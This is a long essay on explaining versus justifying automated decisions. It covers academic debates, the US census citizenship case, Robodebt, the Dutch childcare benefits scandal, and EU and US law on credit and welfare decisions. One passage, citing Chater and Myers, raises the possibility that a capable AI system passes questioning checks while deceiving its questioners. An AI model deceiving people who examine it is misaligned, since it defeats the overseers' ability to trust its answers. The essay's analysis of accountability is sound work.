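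### Robbins's dilemma

Robbins thinks that general principles demanding explainable AI wrongly apply the demand to the system rather than to particular decisions. He asks his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but accepts a shrug when she suddenly starts dancing. Hitting requires a reason because it hurts somebody, but that doesn't mean children must explain everything they do. Similarly, refusing a loan requires an explanation whether a person or an AI system refuses it, while choosing a move in Go does not.

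Robbins concludes that nobody should use opaque machine learning, however accurate, for a decision that requires an explanation. People then have to agree on which decisions require one. OsloMet's *AI and explainability, a non-problem?*, a blog post that largely supports him, points out that they may disagree, and that a decision that seems minor may later have consequences for which someone should answer.

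Robbins thinks that building a powerful model that explains itself would not get around the restriction. If the model's explanation for refusing an applicant were that she is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin, a human checker would overrule the decision. If its explanation for accepting someone were that his debts are low compared with his savings, the checker would let the decision stand. The checker can make these judgements only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable. In that case, according to Robbins, the lender could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. If she doesn't know, she can't use the explanation to judge whether the decision was justified.

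Robbins allows that an explanation could still suggest something new, for example that a certain eye colour is a sign of a disease. But researchers would have to test the idea, and if it proved correct, programmers could add it to the ordinary program.

Robbins leaves out a case in between. People may know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much weight each should have. Suppose a law school chooses its students only by their grades and an entrance test, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Anna has 0.9 for grades and 0.6 for the test, and Ben has 0.6 and 0.85. If grades have weight w and the test has weight 1 − w, Anna comes out ahead when

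0.9w + 0.6(1 − w) > 0.6w + 0.85(1 − w),

which is true when w is greater than about 0.45. The admissions committee can approve of both considerations and still not know which applicant to prefer. Machine learning can help by finding the weights that would best have predicted how earlier students did.

This is a good answer to the dilemma, but it does not justify using an opaque model. The school could learn two weights by logistic regression and publish them. It would have a reason to prefer a neural network only if the considerations interacted in complicated ways. Someone who approved of grades and tests separately might then not approve of how the network combined them. The weights may also differ depending on whether the school asks the software to predict first-year marks or later success as a lawyer.

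Robbins also assumes that anyone who can recognise an unacceptable reason could have listed all the acceptable ones in advance, but people often can't. An editor, for example, can strike out a bad sentence without having rules for writing good ones.

### Judges who don't know what they ought to do

An admissions committee may be unsure not only about the weights but also about whether a law school ought to reward past achievement or future promise, a question that no amount of data about students can settle. Cox, a law professor at Fordham University, calls this normative uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what one ought to do. She uses this idea against both sides of the debate about whether people have a right to a human decision. The Hercules in her title is the ideal judge imagined by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin.

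Supporters of human judges argue that machines can't provide what Cox calls an aligned explanation, in which the reasons that justify a decision also led to it. Cox replies that good judges often can't provide one either. Her argument, unlike those based on the experiments with stockings and photographs, doesn't depend on people being biased or mistaken about their own reasons.

She imagines that Turner sees an empty self-driving car heading for a crowded junction. Turner hacks into it and forces it to turn, which saves the crowd but injures Primo, a cyclist. Primo sues. The judge thinks two legal theories are equally likely to be correct. On one theory, Turner acted out of public necessity and owes nothing. On the other, necessity is no defence for someone who uses another person's body as a mere means of saving others. Each theory implies that a ruling based on the other would be an obvious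 and serious mistake.

Cox argues that the judge can rationally toss a coin, since he has no reason to prefer either option. Suppose it favours Turner. If the judge admits to the coin toss in his opinion, he issues a ruling that both theories condemn, because neither treats the case as a toss-up. He therefore writes that public necessity is a complete defence and leaves out the coin. His opinion gives a justification for the ruling but does not explain what led him to it.

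Ties like this are rare, but Cox argues that the same thing happens when a judge is more confident in one theory and weighs how bad each possible mistake would be. The gap she describes is less troubling than a hidden prejudice, because the judge considered only rulings he could defend in law, and Primo's accent played no part. But Primo can't tell from the opinion which kind of gap he is facing. The published reason will at least guide later cases, which a separate explanation of an opaque model can't do.

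Supporters of machine decision-making argue that people really want a better decision, not a human one. If people fear bias, for example, they should choose whichever decision-maker is less biased, and engineers may be able to make the machine less biased than a human. Cox objects that this assumes people know what "better" means. When they don't, engineers tend to choose the most plausible theory and build it into the machine, which she considers irrational for two reasons.

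Suppose the designers of an automated judge are 51 per cent confident in a theory that allows a ruling for either party, and 49 per cent confident in one that allows only a ruling for the plaintiff. Both theories allow a ruling for the plaintiff. A machine that follows only the more plausible theory may still rule for the defendant, which creates a large risk of error for no benefit.

The other problem concerns the stakes. Suppose the designers are 90 per cent confident in a theory that favours the defendant but treats a ruling for the plaintiff as a minor mistake. The rival theory favours the plaintiff and treats a ruling for the defendant as a disaster. If the minor mistake counts as 1 and the disaster as 100, the expected costs are

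ruling for the plaintiff: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
ruling for the defendant: 0.1 × 100 = 10.

The machine would rule for the defendant because its designers gave it only the favoured theory. They could try to program it to do this calculation instead, but Cox warns that mistakes under rival theories may not be measurable on a common scale, or on any scale. She says nobody has a general solution to this problem.

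Human institutions also choose a theory and build it into their rules. A bank does this without a computer when it tells its officers to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income. Cox's argument is therefore mainly against settling too much in advance. She accepts this to some extent, and asks how many decisions an institution should settle at once, which she calls the scope of choice. Machines of the usual design settle many at once, while people can leave more open.

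It makes sense to settle driving decisions in advance. Human drivers also need fixed rules, such as not swerving for squirrels, because they have no time to think in the moment. A self-driving car that can't cope with kangaroos may still be the better choice where kangaroos are rare. Courts exist partly to deal with hard cases, so they have more reason to judge each case individually.

Cox thinks machines may still have a role in normative questions. Some researchers are designing systems that treat their objective as uncertain, act cautiously and ask people what they want. Such systems could decide more case by case, but only in conversation with people. She also suggests that judges could use language models to help them think through normative questions. Opacity worries her less there, presumably because the judge still has to make and defend the decision.

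Welfare offices need both fixed rules and individual judgement. Having the same income limit for everybody lets claimants plan and stops officials from playing favourites. Assessing care is more like the work of a court, since someone will eventually have a combination of conditions that the designers did not foresee. An explanation might have shown Dobbs which condition the algorithm had ignored, but she also needed an official with the authority to change the result.

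## Explaining a decision and justifying it

An official who overrules an algorithm usually has to write down why. She may grant a claimant more hours of care because the claimant reminds her of her own mother, but write that the claimant's two illnesses make each other worse, which is a good reason to grant them. An explanation of her decision has to mention her mother, but a justification doesn't.

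In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) base their account of automated decisions on this difference between motivating and normative reasons. Their example is John, who fears that he has caught a disease that spreads through blood. He knows that the donation van that visits his university tests donated blood and tells donors if it finds the disease. He could ask his doctor for a test but can't be bothered, so he gives blood. He wants to know whether he has the disease and believes that donating is an easy way to find out. These reasons explain his decision but don't justify it, because his blood might put somebody at risk and the doctor's test would have told him the same thing.

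### A right to a justification

Babic and colleagues argue that people subject to automated decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or social care, need a justification rather than an explanation. They favour interpretable models where these work, but they doubt that developers will give up large models, and for data such as images a simple model that performs as well may not exist. The usual substitute for an interpretable model is a post hoc tool, which typically fits a simple formula to one decision made by an opaque model. They regard this formula as a rationalisation because it may fit one refused applicant but not the next. It is meant to give a motivating reason but does not, and it does not reliably give a normative reason either, because the tool looks for a good fit rather than for moral considerations.

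People can justify a decision without such tools, because they can argue about whether it is right without knowing what happened inside the model. On the account that Babic and colleagues find most promising, a system is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. If the system is also reliable, they think people can trust it without understanding it.

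They add that an explanation often wouldn't settle what people are worried about. If a hospital's model predicts when patients will die, the difficult question is whether to tell them, and explaining how the model calculated the date doesn't answer it. If a transparent program for allocating organs weighed all the right factors but also marked down anyone who drove a red sports car, people who understood it would trust it less.

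The sports car is an awkward example for Babic and colleagues' thesis. Understanding reduces trust here because it exposes a fault. Patients who heard only a general defence of the program, with its list of sensible medical factors, would have kept trusting it. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that understanding can give people grounds for distrust, which seems a good reason to want explanations.

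### Tom's place in the kidney queue

The paper's main case concerns Tom, who needs a kidney when there aren't enough for everyone. An automated system places him low in the queue, and he demands to know why. To justify his place, somebody would have to consider how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and whether he could cope with major surgery. They might also compare the years of good health he could expect with those other patients could expect. Some considerations, such as his race or religion, may be off limits whatever the consequences.

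Babic and colleagues then describe a queue of 100 patients. Fifty are Black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health, and fifty are white, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health. The system puts the white patients in the first 50 places and Tom, who is Black, in place 57. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this.

They consider whether a lottery would have given the hospital a justification, since it could then say that everyone had the same chance. They think a lottery might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency, but that it seems the wrong way to allocate organs in ordinary circumstances.

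Even where a lottery would be acceptable, it justifies Tom's place only if the hospital held one. A fair draw would put all fifty white patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so nobody should believe the hospital without very good evidence. Justifications that appeal to a fair procedure therefore depend on a true account of what happened. Such an account is a kind of explanation, though it needn't describe the inside of a neural network.

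A defence of outcomes can also depend on causes, as another of their examples shows. During a flu outbreak, doctors decide to treat the sickest patients first, and later discover that they have refused Black patients four times as often as white ones. If the white patients were sicker, the rule still looks sound. But if the doctors' measure of sickness misses illness more often in Black patients, the rule has not put the sickest first. The doctors have to find out which happened before they can defend their decisions.

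### One refused loan, explained twice

A lender approves an application if income minus half of debt is at least 30, with all amounts in thousands. An applicant with an income of 32 and debts of 10 scores

32 − 10/2 = 27,

so the lender refuses her. If she had earned 3 more, she would have scored 35 − 5 = 30. If she had owed 6 less, she would have scored 32 − 2 = 30. Either change would have got her the loan, so both statements explain the refusal, and with such a simple formula anyone can check that they are true. Neither shows that 30 is a fair threshold.

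Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, makes a similar point about Nora, a competent candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Existing tools could show Nora which parts of her CV mattered. They could also show her that Aron, who got the post, has a very similar CV but stayed longer in his jobs. Nora would still not know why anyone should trust the prediction. Kasirzadeh argues that decisions based on such predictions rest on the normative claim that this way of calculating is the right one. The lender makes a claim of this kind when it counts half of a person's debt, and again when it sets the threshold at 30.

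The lender could defend the threshold. Suppose it gains 1 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses 9 on each default. It breaks even when 90 per cent repay, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. If its records show that 90 per cent of borrowers with a score of 30 repay, and fewer do at lower scores, 30 is the lowest score at which it doesn't lose money. The applicant could reply that the formula leaves out her unusually low rent, or that a publicly owned bank should accept some losses. They could have this argument even if the score came from a neural network, because it concerns how often people with a given score repay, not how the network calculates the score. Babic and colleagues seem to be right on this point.

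Now suppose the applicant really owes 4 and a clerk typed 10. Her correct score is 30, and she should have got the loan. The lender's defence of its threshold is as good as before, and she could accept all of it without discovering the mistake. If the lender told her that owing 6 less would have changed the result, she would notice the mistake at once, because she owes only 4. Babic and colleagues would not have to defend a refusal based on a false figure. But somebody has to find the error, and the applicant can do that only with an explanation or at least a copy of her data.

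### Judges and their written reasons

American appeal courts work much as Babic and colleagues recommend. An appeal judge generally accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. She may suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor favours the police, but she reviews the reasons he gave. Lawyers can likewise assess his arguments about whether "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act include wetlands without knowing whether he wants to protect wetlands. Cox's judge, who secretly tossed a coin between two legal theories, could pass this kind of review.

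A trial judge has heard the case, though, and may change his mind if he can't write a convincing opinion. Someone who justifies an opaque model's output starts from a finished result, like a clerk writing the opinion for a judge who announced only who won. In a close case, a good clerk could write a convincing opinion for either side. No clerk could convincingly defend the queue with all fifty white patients in front, but in an ordinary queue she could probably defend putting Tom at either 52 or 57. Tom would learn from her justification that his place was within the acceptable range, but not why he got 57 instead of 52.

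Babic and colleagues accept that an appeal court would care about evidence that the trial judge took a bribe, but they treat this as an extreme exception. A bribed judge can write a flawless opinion, so the bribe would not matter if only the quality of the reasons counted. One reason the bribe matters is that he would have written an equally good opinion for the other side if that side had paid him more, so his reasons had no influence on who won. The same can happen without a bribe when people settle on a result first and look for reasons afterwards.

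### The census question

Wilbur Ross, the US Secretary of Commerce, faced an accusation like this in the Supreme Court case *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018 he had decided to add a question about citizenship to the 2020 census. The only reason he gave was that the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, a law against racial discrimination in voting. The Census Bureau preferred to use existing government records and predicted that the question would reduce response rates among noncitizen households by 5.1 per cent.

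Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Ross's choice was "reasonable and reasonably explained", because the evidence was uncertain and it was up to Ross to weigh the risks. According to the legal news site SCOTUSblog, Roberts then joined the four liberal justices in ruling that the stated justification was a pretext. They sent the decision back to the department.

The department's own records had persuaded them. About a week after taking office, Ross had begun working to restore the question, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question but thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get a request for it from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest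 only after Ross had personally contacted the Attorney General, and their formal request drew heavily on material from Ross's staff.

Most of what the U.S. Supreme Court wrote about motive supports the comparison with appeal judges. Courts normally judge an agency's decision by the explanation the agency gave at the time. They may not reject that explanation just because officials also had unstated reasons, including political ones. They may investigate officials' thinking only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. Ross lost because his only stated reason seemed contrived. The majority held that the law requires agencies to give genuine justifications, which courts and the public can examine. It did not rule that the question was unlawful, so Ross was free to try again.

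Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two colleagues, objected that the inquiry should have ended once the Court found Ross's reasoning adequate. He thought the evidence showed at most that Ross also had other reasons, and feared that opponents of any policy would now accuse officials of hiding their motives. Justice Samuel Alito went further, denying that courts have any authority to ask whether Ross's stated reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons", as quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*.

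The ruling is a problem for the view that a good normative reason is always enough, since Ross had offered one that passed the ordinary test. But it still allows an honest justification of an opaque system. Suppose a hospital writes a medical defence of Tom's place in the queue and presents it as the reason the model put him there. If nobody knows whether the model used those considerations, the hospital is making a claim about the model that it can't support. It could avoid giving a pretext by telling him that it doesn't know why the model ranked him 57th, and then explaining why it considers the place acceptable, though he might find that answer unsatisfying.

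### When the real ground was forbidden

Ross's unstated reasons may have been lawful. A decision with a sound justification is more troubling when it was actually made for a reason the law forbids. Thomas noted that a claim of unlawful bias, such as religious discrimination, would be a separate matter from whether an agency had explained itself adequately.

Suppose a loan officer refuses the applicant with a score of 27 because he dislikes her accent, then writes in her file that she scored below 30. What he wrote is true and, if the threshold is fair, it is a good reason to refuse her. If he approves other people with a score of 27 because he likes their accents, 30 is not his real threshold, and anyone who compares the files can discover this. If he refuses everyone below 30, a fair officer would also have refused her, but she can still object to being treated with contempt. The next applicant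 with her accent has reason to worry even with a score of 35.

A model that marks loan applicants down for their accent presumably feels no contempt for them, so the complaint of contempt may be weaker than against a human lender. The worry that later applicants will be marked down too is greater, since the lender may use the same model on thousands of people. A sound justification for one refusal therefore doesn't justify keeping the model.

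This is also a problem for Babic and colleagues, who claim that a justification requires only normative reasons but allow that Tom's race should perhaps never enter the calculation. That is a rule about what may influence the decision, and defending Tom's place on medical grounds doesn't show that the hospital followed it. Auditors would have to learn something about what influenced the model. They could change the race recorded in his file and see whether his place changes, although other entries in the file may carry the same information. They could also check whether patients with similar medical needs get similar places.

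These tests give only a partial explanation, and people can run them without following the model's calculations. Babic and colleagues can accept them, because they say that a justification may rest on the process as well as the outcomes. But then justifying a decision is less distinct from explaining it than their thesis suggests.

### Does the law need someone with motives?

Administrative law often requires public agencies to give reasons for their decisions. Legal scholars disagree about whether those reasons must have actually motivated anyone. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, think they must. They respond to the argument that human officials are opaque too by saying that courts want to know which considerations an official thought favoured her decision, not what happened in her brain.

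Sarid and Ben-Zvi give the example of a lactose-intolerant woman who refuses cake because she wrongly believes it contains milk. She has a motivating reason, which she can state and others can correct, but no normative reason, since the cake would not harm her. Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that officials sometimes give false reasons, but they think people can usually report what they considered, whereas an opaque model provides no considerations for anyone to examine.

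They also doubt that an agency can make up for this by describing how it built and tested the model. They imagine an official who refuses someone benefits and explains only who appointed her, under which law, and how she guards against bias. Her explanation could be true and still give the claimant no reason for the refusal. Sarid and Ben-Zvi consider this a failure to respect the claimant as a rational person, but say that more accurate decisions may often outweigh it.

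Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, reply that what moved any particular official is legally irrelevant. An official who has to defend a decision reconstructs the institution's reasons and leaves out her own. The test is how well those reasons show that the decision follows the law. If a machine can produce reasons as good as a person's, its lack of motives is no obstacle to legal explainability. They add that legal systems require reviewable decisions largely because people's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable.

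The two sides are closer than they appear. Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that complex institutions can have motivating reasons and that agencies present these officially. The two sides still disagree about whether an institution must actually have considered the reasons it gives. The census case is a problem for both. Sarid and Ben-Zvi claim that the Court declined to examine whether good reasons supported the census question, but Roberts spent several pages on whether the choice was reasonable. Ross lost even though his reason was good enough, which conflicts with Slosser and Olsen's claim that only the quality of the reasons counts.

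The Court found the mismatch without Ross's testimony, relying on letters, dates and the accounts of his staff. An institution can therefore have motives in a sense that outsiders can investigate without knowing what anyone was thinking. An agency that buys an opaque model also leaves records of what it wanted, which alternatives it rejected and what the tests showed. A court could use these records to decide whether the agency's reasons for adopting the model were genuine, but it would learn much less about why the model gave one claimant a low score.

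Whether that is enough depends partly on what administrative law is for. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) expects that agencies using machine learning could readily meet the law's established principles, and might even improve on their current expertise and democratic accountability. In the same issue of *Daedalus*, Bell (2021) points to the principle that agencies should judge people individually by criteria announced in advance. An agency can't easily announce criteria it doesn't know, so Bell's objection seems stronger for decisions about individual claimants than for decisions about, for example, which factories to inspect first.

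### Explaining as answering questions

In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a mathematician who works on genomics, describe explanation and justification as an exchange, whereas the discussion so far has treated them as a text that somebody hands over. People give unreliable accounts of themselves but still get along, because they question one another. They ask what would have happened in a different situation, point out contradictions and remember what the other person said last time. Chater and Myers want people to question AI systems in the same way for as long as the systems are in use, not only in safety tests before release.

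They warn that a capable system could pass all these checks and still be unreliable, or even be trying to deceive its questioners. The danger is greatest when the answers can be compared only with other answers. The loan applicant is better protected if she is allowed to test what she is told. If a chatbot tells her that her debts made no difference, she can ask the lender to rerun her application with debts of 4 instead of 10. The score rises from 27 to 30, so she knows that the chatbot was wrong, even if its answers were consistent with one another.

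Questioning can also test a justification. Babic and colleagues value justifications partly because they force whoever holds power to say something that others can challenge. If doctors say that they treated the poorest patients first, people can ask whether that was right, and why the same doctors were treating the sickest first a month ago. Babic and colleagues would not require a justification for every output. It would make no sense for each trade by a share-trading program, but they think a patient who is refused scarce treatment may have a right to one. In cases between these, people might get a justification if they apply for it, as they can appeal against a court's decision.

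Babic and colleagues want people to write these justifications, because they think facts alone can't settle which moral principle should take priority. Slosser and Olsen would judge the reasons by their quality, whoever or whatever wrote them. A machine could certainly draft a good argument for the lender's threshold, but the applicant can't hold the lender to it until someone with authority adopts it and agrees to apply it to the next person who scores 30.

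## What companies and governments must explain by law

The law often requires lenders to give reasons for their decisions. Lawmakers can require three things from an organisation that automates decisions: an explanation of what produced the decision, a justification for it, or a human reviewer with the power to change it. The Australian and Dutch governments harmed large numbers of welfare claimants by automating decisions without enough of these safeguards.

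### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme known as Robodebt to find people who had been overpaid benefits. A claimant's benefit depended on her fortnightly income, but her tax return showed only her annual income. The scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with the income she had reported. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the scheme issued a debt notice without human oversight, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*.

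Suppose a woman earns 2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of 500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. The benefit falls by half of any income above 100. She had no income while she was claiming, so she was entitled to all of it. Averaging spreads her 26,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives her an imaginary income of 1,000 in each. On that figure her benefit should have been

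500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 50,

so the scheme would demand 13 × 450 = 5,850 from a woman who owed nothing.

Under the robodebt scheme, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. It also reports that the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019 and that an A$1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020. Catherine Holmes, who led a public inquiry into the scheme, called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface to her report (reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023).

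The main fault was that the government had no justification to give the woman in the example. An average is not evidence of what somebody earned in a particular fortnight, and the law didn't let officials treat it as if it were. Opacity was a lesser fault, since anyone can follow the arithmetic and an honest letter could have explained it in two sentences. Such a letter would have helped her by showing that the average ignored her months without work.

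Claimants could appeal, but a successful appeal corrected only one debt. Tribunal members rejected income averaging in many decisions while the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Disability, disadvantage or distress prevented some people from even answering the letters.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

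The Dutch tax authority combined rigid rules with a model trained on data. From 2013 it used the model to score applications for childcare benefit by risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. For part of that time, one of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no information about why an application had scored high.

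The authority enforced its rules so strictly that a check could ruin a family. Suppose a year of childcare cost €12,000, of which the state paid €10,000 in advance and the parent had to pay €2,000. If the parent could prove she had paid only €1,800, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back, rather than an amount proportional to the missing €200. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Early estimates were that about 26,000 parents had been wronged, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

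Opacity, lack of justification and lack of appeal all contributed to the harm here. Officials couldn't tell why the model had flagged a family. Nobody could defend treating foreign nationality as a sign of fraud, or taking back 10,000 over a gap of 200. When parents went to court, judges upheld the rule. Explaining the risk score would have addressed only the opacity, and some families got into trouble without a score. Investigators suspected everyone who used a particular childcare agency, and those parents then faced the same all-or-nothing rule.

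In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) distinguish hand-coded systems, whose rules people write, from systems that learn their rules from data. They warn researchers not to cite the dangers of opaque risk scores and then study a rule-based calculator. A hand-coded rule can be easy to read and still discriminate. In their example, an office refuses a benefit to anyone who has been out of work for more than six months, which may penalise women on maternity leave. Robodebt was also hand-coded, so a law aimed only at opaque models would not have covered it.

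### The GDPR and the €10 phone contract

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

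Article 22 of the GDPR provides for a human reviewer, and Article 15(1)(h) provides for an explanation, but neither requires a lender to show that its threshold is fair. Other laws prohibit some grounds for a decision. For example, the EU bans insurers from setting prices by sex.

In 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on it. The case, which is the subject of the commentary *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. When a lender relies on a score this heavily, the score has replaced the lender's judgement, even if a loan officer signs the letter. The agency therefore can't escape Article 22 just by saying that it only calculates scores and that the lender decides.

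In February 2025 the Court of Justice decided what an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that her credit standing was too low. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that the refusal was hard to understand because her score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her meaningful information, and the court that had to enforce this finding asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to do.

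The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, says the agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. This requires an explanation in the strict sense. A plausible account of how credit scores usually work would not be enough, and neither would a good argument that she was a bad risk.

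The agency can't meet the demand by handing over its algorithm either, because that would not be concise and intelligible enough. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* adds that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is acceptable. The Court suggested that the agency might tell the customer how much a change in her data would have altered the result.

The lender whose formula gave an applicant 27 of the 30 points she needed can easily do this, since 3 more points for income would have been enough. A lender with a neural network can look for similar changes by running her application again with altered figures. But it may find hundreds, and the suggestion doesn't specify which ones the lender should mention. The lender could truthfully tell her that ten more years at the same address would have got her the loan, and leave out that a slightly smaller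 debt would have too.

The Court also ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A member state may not pass a law that excludes the customer's right to an explanation as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* concludes that Section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act was therefore unlawful. The customer might never see the disputed formula, but a judge can check whether the company has described it accurately.

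National data protection authorities enforce both articles and can impose fines. Individuals can also complain to them, go to court and claim compensation, but a court case can take years. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, which concerned a contract worth €10 a month, the customer waited three years just for the Court of Justice of the EU to answer the questions that the Viennese court sent in February 2022.

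The EU may soon change these rules. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on a package of amendments to the GDPR. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that a company could treat a request for information as excessive if it can show abusive intent, for example a series of nearly identical requests meant only to harm it. *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), written on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the European Commission's original proposal would weaken Article 22, because a company could call automation necessary merely because it had designed its service that way. The amendments are not yet law. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not adopted a position when The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*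 (2026) covered the vote.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR offers a person little if an official considers the software's advice and then makes the decision himself. The EU's AI Act covers such cases. Article 86 of the Act (current text in the European Commission's *Article 86*) lets a person demand a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies if the decision rests on the output of a system that the Act classes as high-risk, such as one used in hiring, education or access to essential services, and has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

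Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation that made the decision. An employer would have to tell a rejected applicant whether software ranked her, whether anyone looked beyond that ranking, and what counted most in the decision. The employer doesn't have to show that its reasons were good or appoint someone to reconsider them. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it, and AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, has published an argument that it may therefore remain secondary to the GDPR.

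It is hard to say when Article 86 starts to apply. The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, according to the consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. A few days before that date, the EU's AI Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in hiring, credit or welfare.

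The postponement covers three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so formally people have had this right since 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed provisions include those that class a system as high-risk. A company could argue quite convincingly that no hiring or credit system counts as high-risk before December 2027, and that nobody can use the right until then.

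The amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installs a scoring model in 2027 and never redesigns it might therefore claim that Article 86 doesn't apply. Public authorities and their suppliers have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if their systems haven't changed.

A person who gets no explanation can complain to her country's market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act. Several member states have not yet appointed one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

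### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying only that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered.

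The lender's duty to explain a refusal is limited. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough as a reason. The notice does not have to include a justification for using that factor, although the Equal Credit Opportunity Act separately bans discrimination on grounds such as race and sex. No one is required to review the refusal.

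Even with a simple formula, a lender has some choice about which reason to give. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. The lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed or for all applicants, and then report the factors on which she falls furthest short. The figures below use the same formula as before, income minus half of debt, with invented averages.

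| | Points for income | Points for debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 32 | −5 | 27 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 38 | −8 | 30 |
| Average of all applicants | 33 | −2 | 31 |

Compared with people who barely passed, she is 6 points short on income and 3 points ahead on debt, so the lender gives income as the reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 1 point short on income and 3 points short on debt, so the lender lists debt first. Both notices describe the same formula correctly, but the first might lead her to look for better pay and the second to pay off her debt.

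The methods also assume that each factor has its own points. A neural network has no such points, so the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution with a tool such as SHAP. The reason it then sends her may be wrong, even if it is specific and easy to read.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that oversees lending, issued a circular on complex models. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary, the Bureau held that lenders can't excuse a failure to comply by saying their technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. In 2023 the Bureau added that a lender may not just tick a reason on the government's sample form if the real reason is something else.

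The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other documents. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 one. According to NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the Bureau withdrew the documents generally because its policy is now not to issue guidance, and it did not question the content of any of them. It said it would review whether to reinstate some.

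The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, and neither contains an exception for opaque models. A lender that can't work out why its network refused someone still breaks the law if it sends no specific reasons. But an applicant can no longer cite a current Bureau statement that says so. She can still sue for damages, and the Bureau and other federal regulators can enforce the duty.

### Human review in California and model checks in Canada

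A worker fired by software may care less about the reason than about finding someone who can reinstate her. In September 2026, California adopted a law on firing decisions that AI makes alone. A ban on such decisions guarantees a human reviewer, but if the ban is weak, a manager could comply by clicking "approve" on every dismissal the software proposes.

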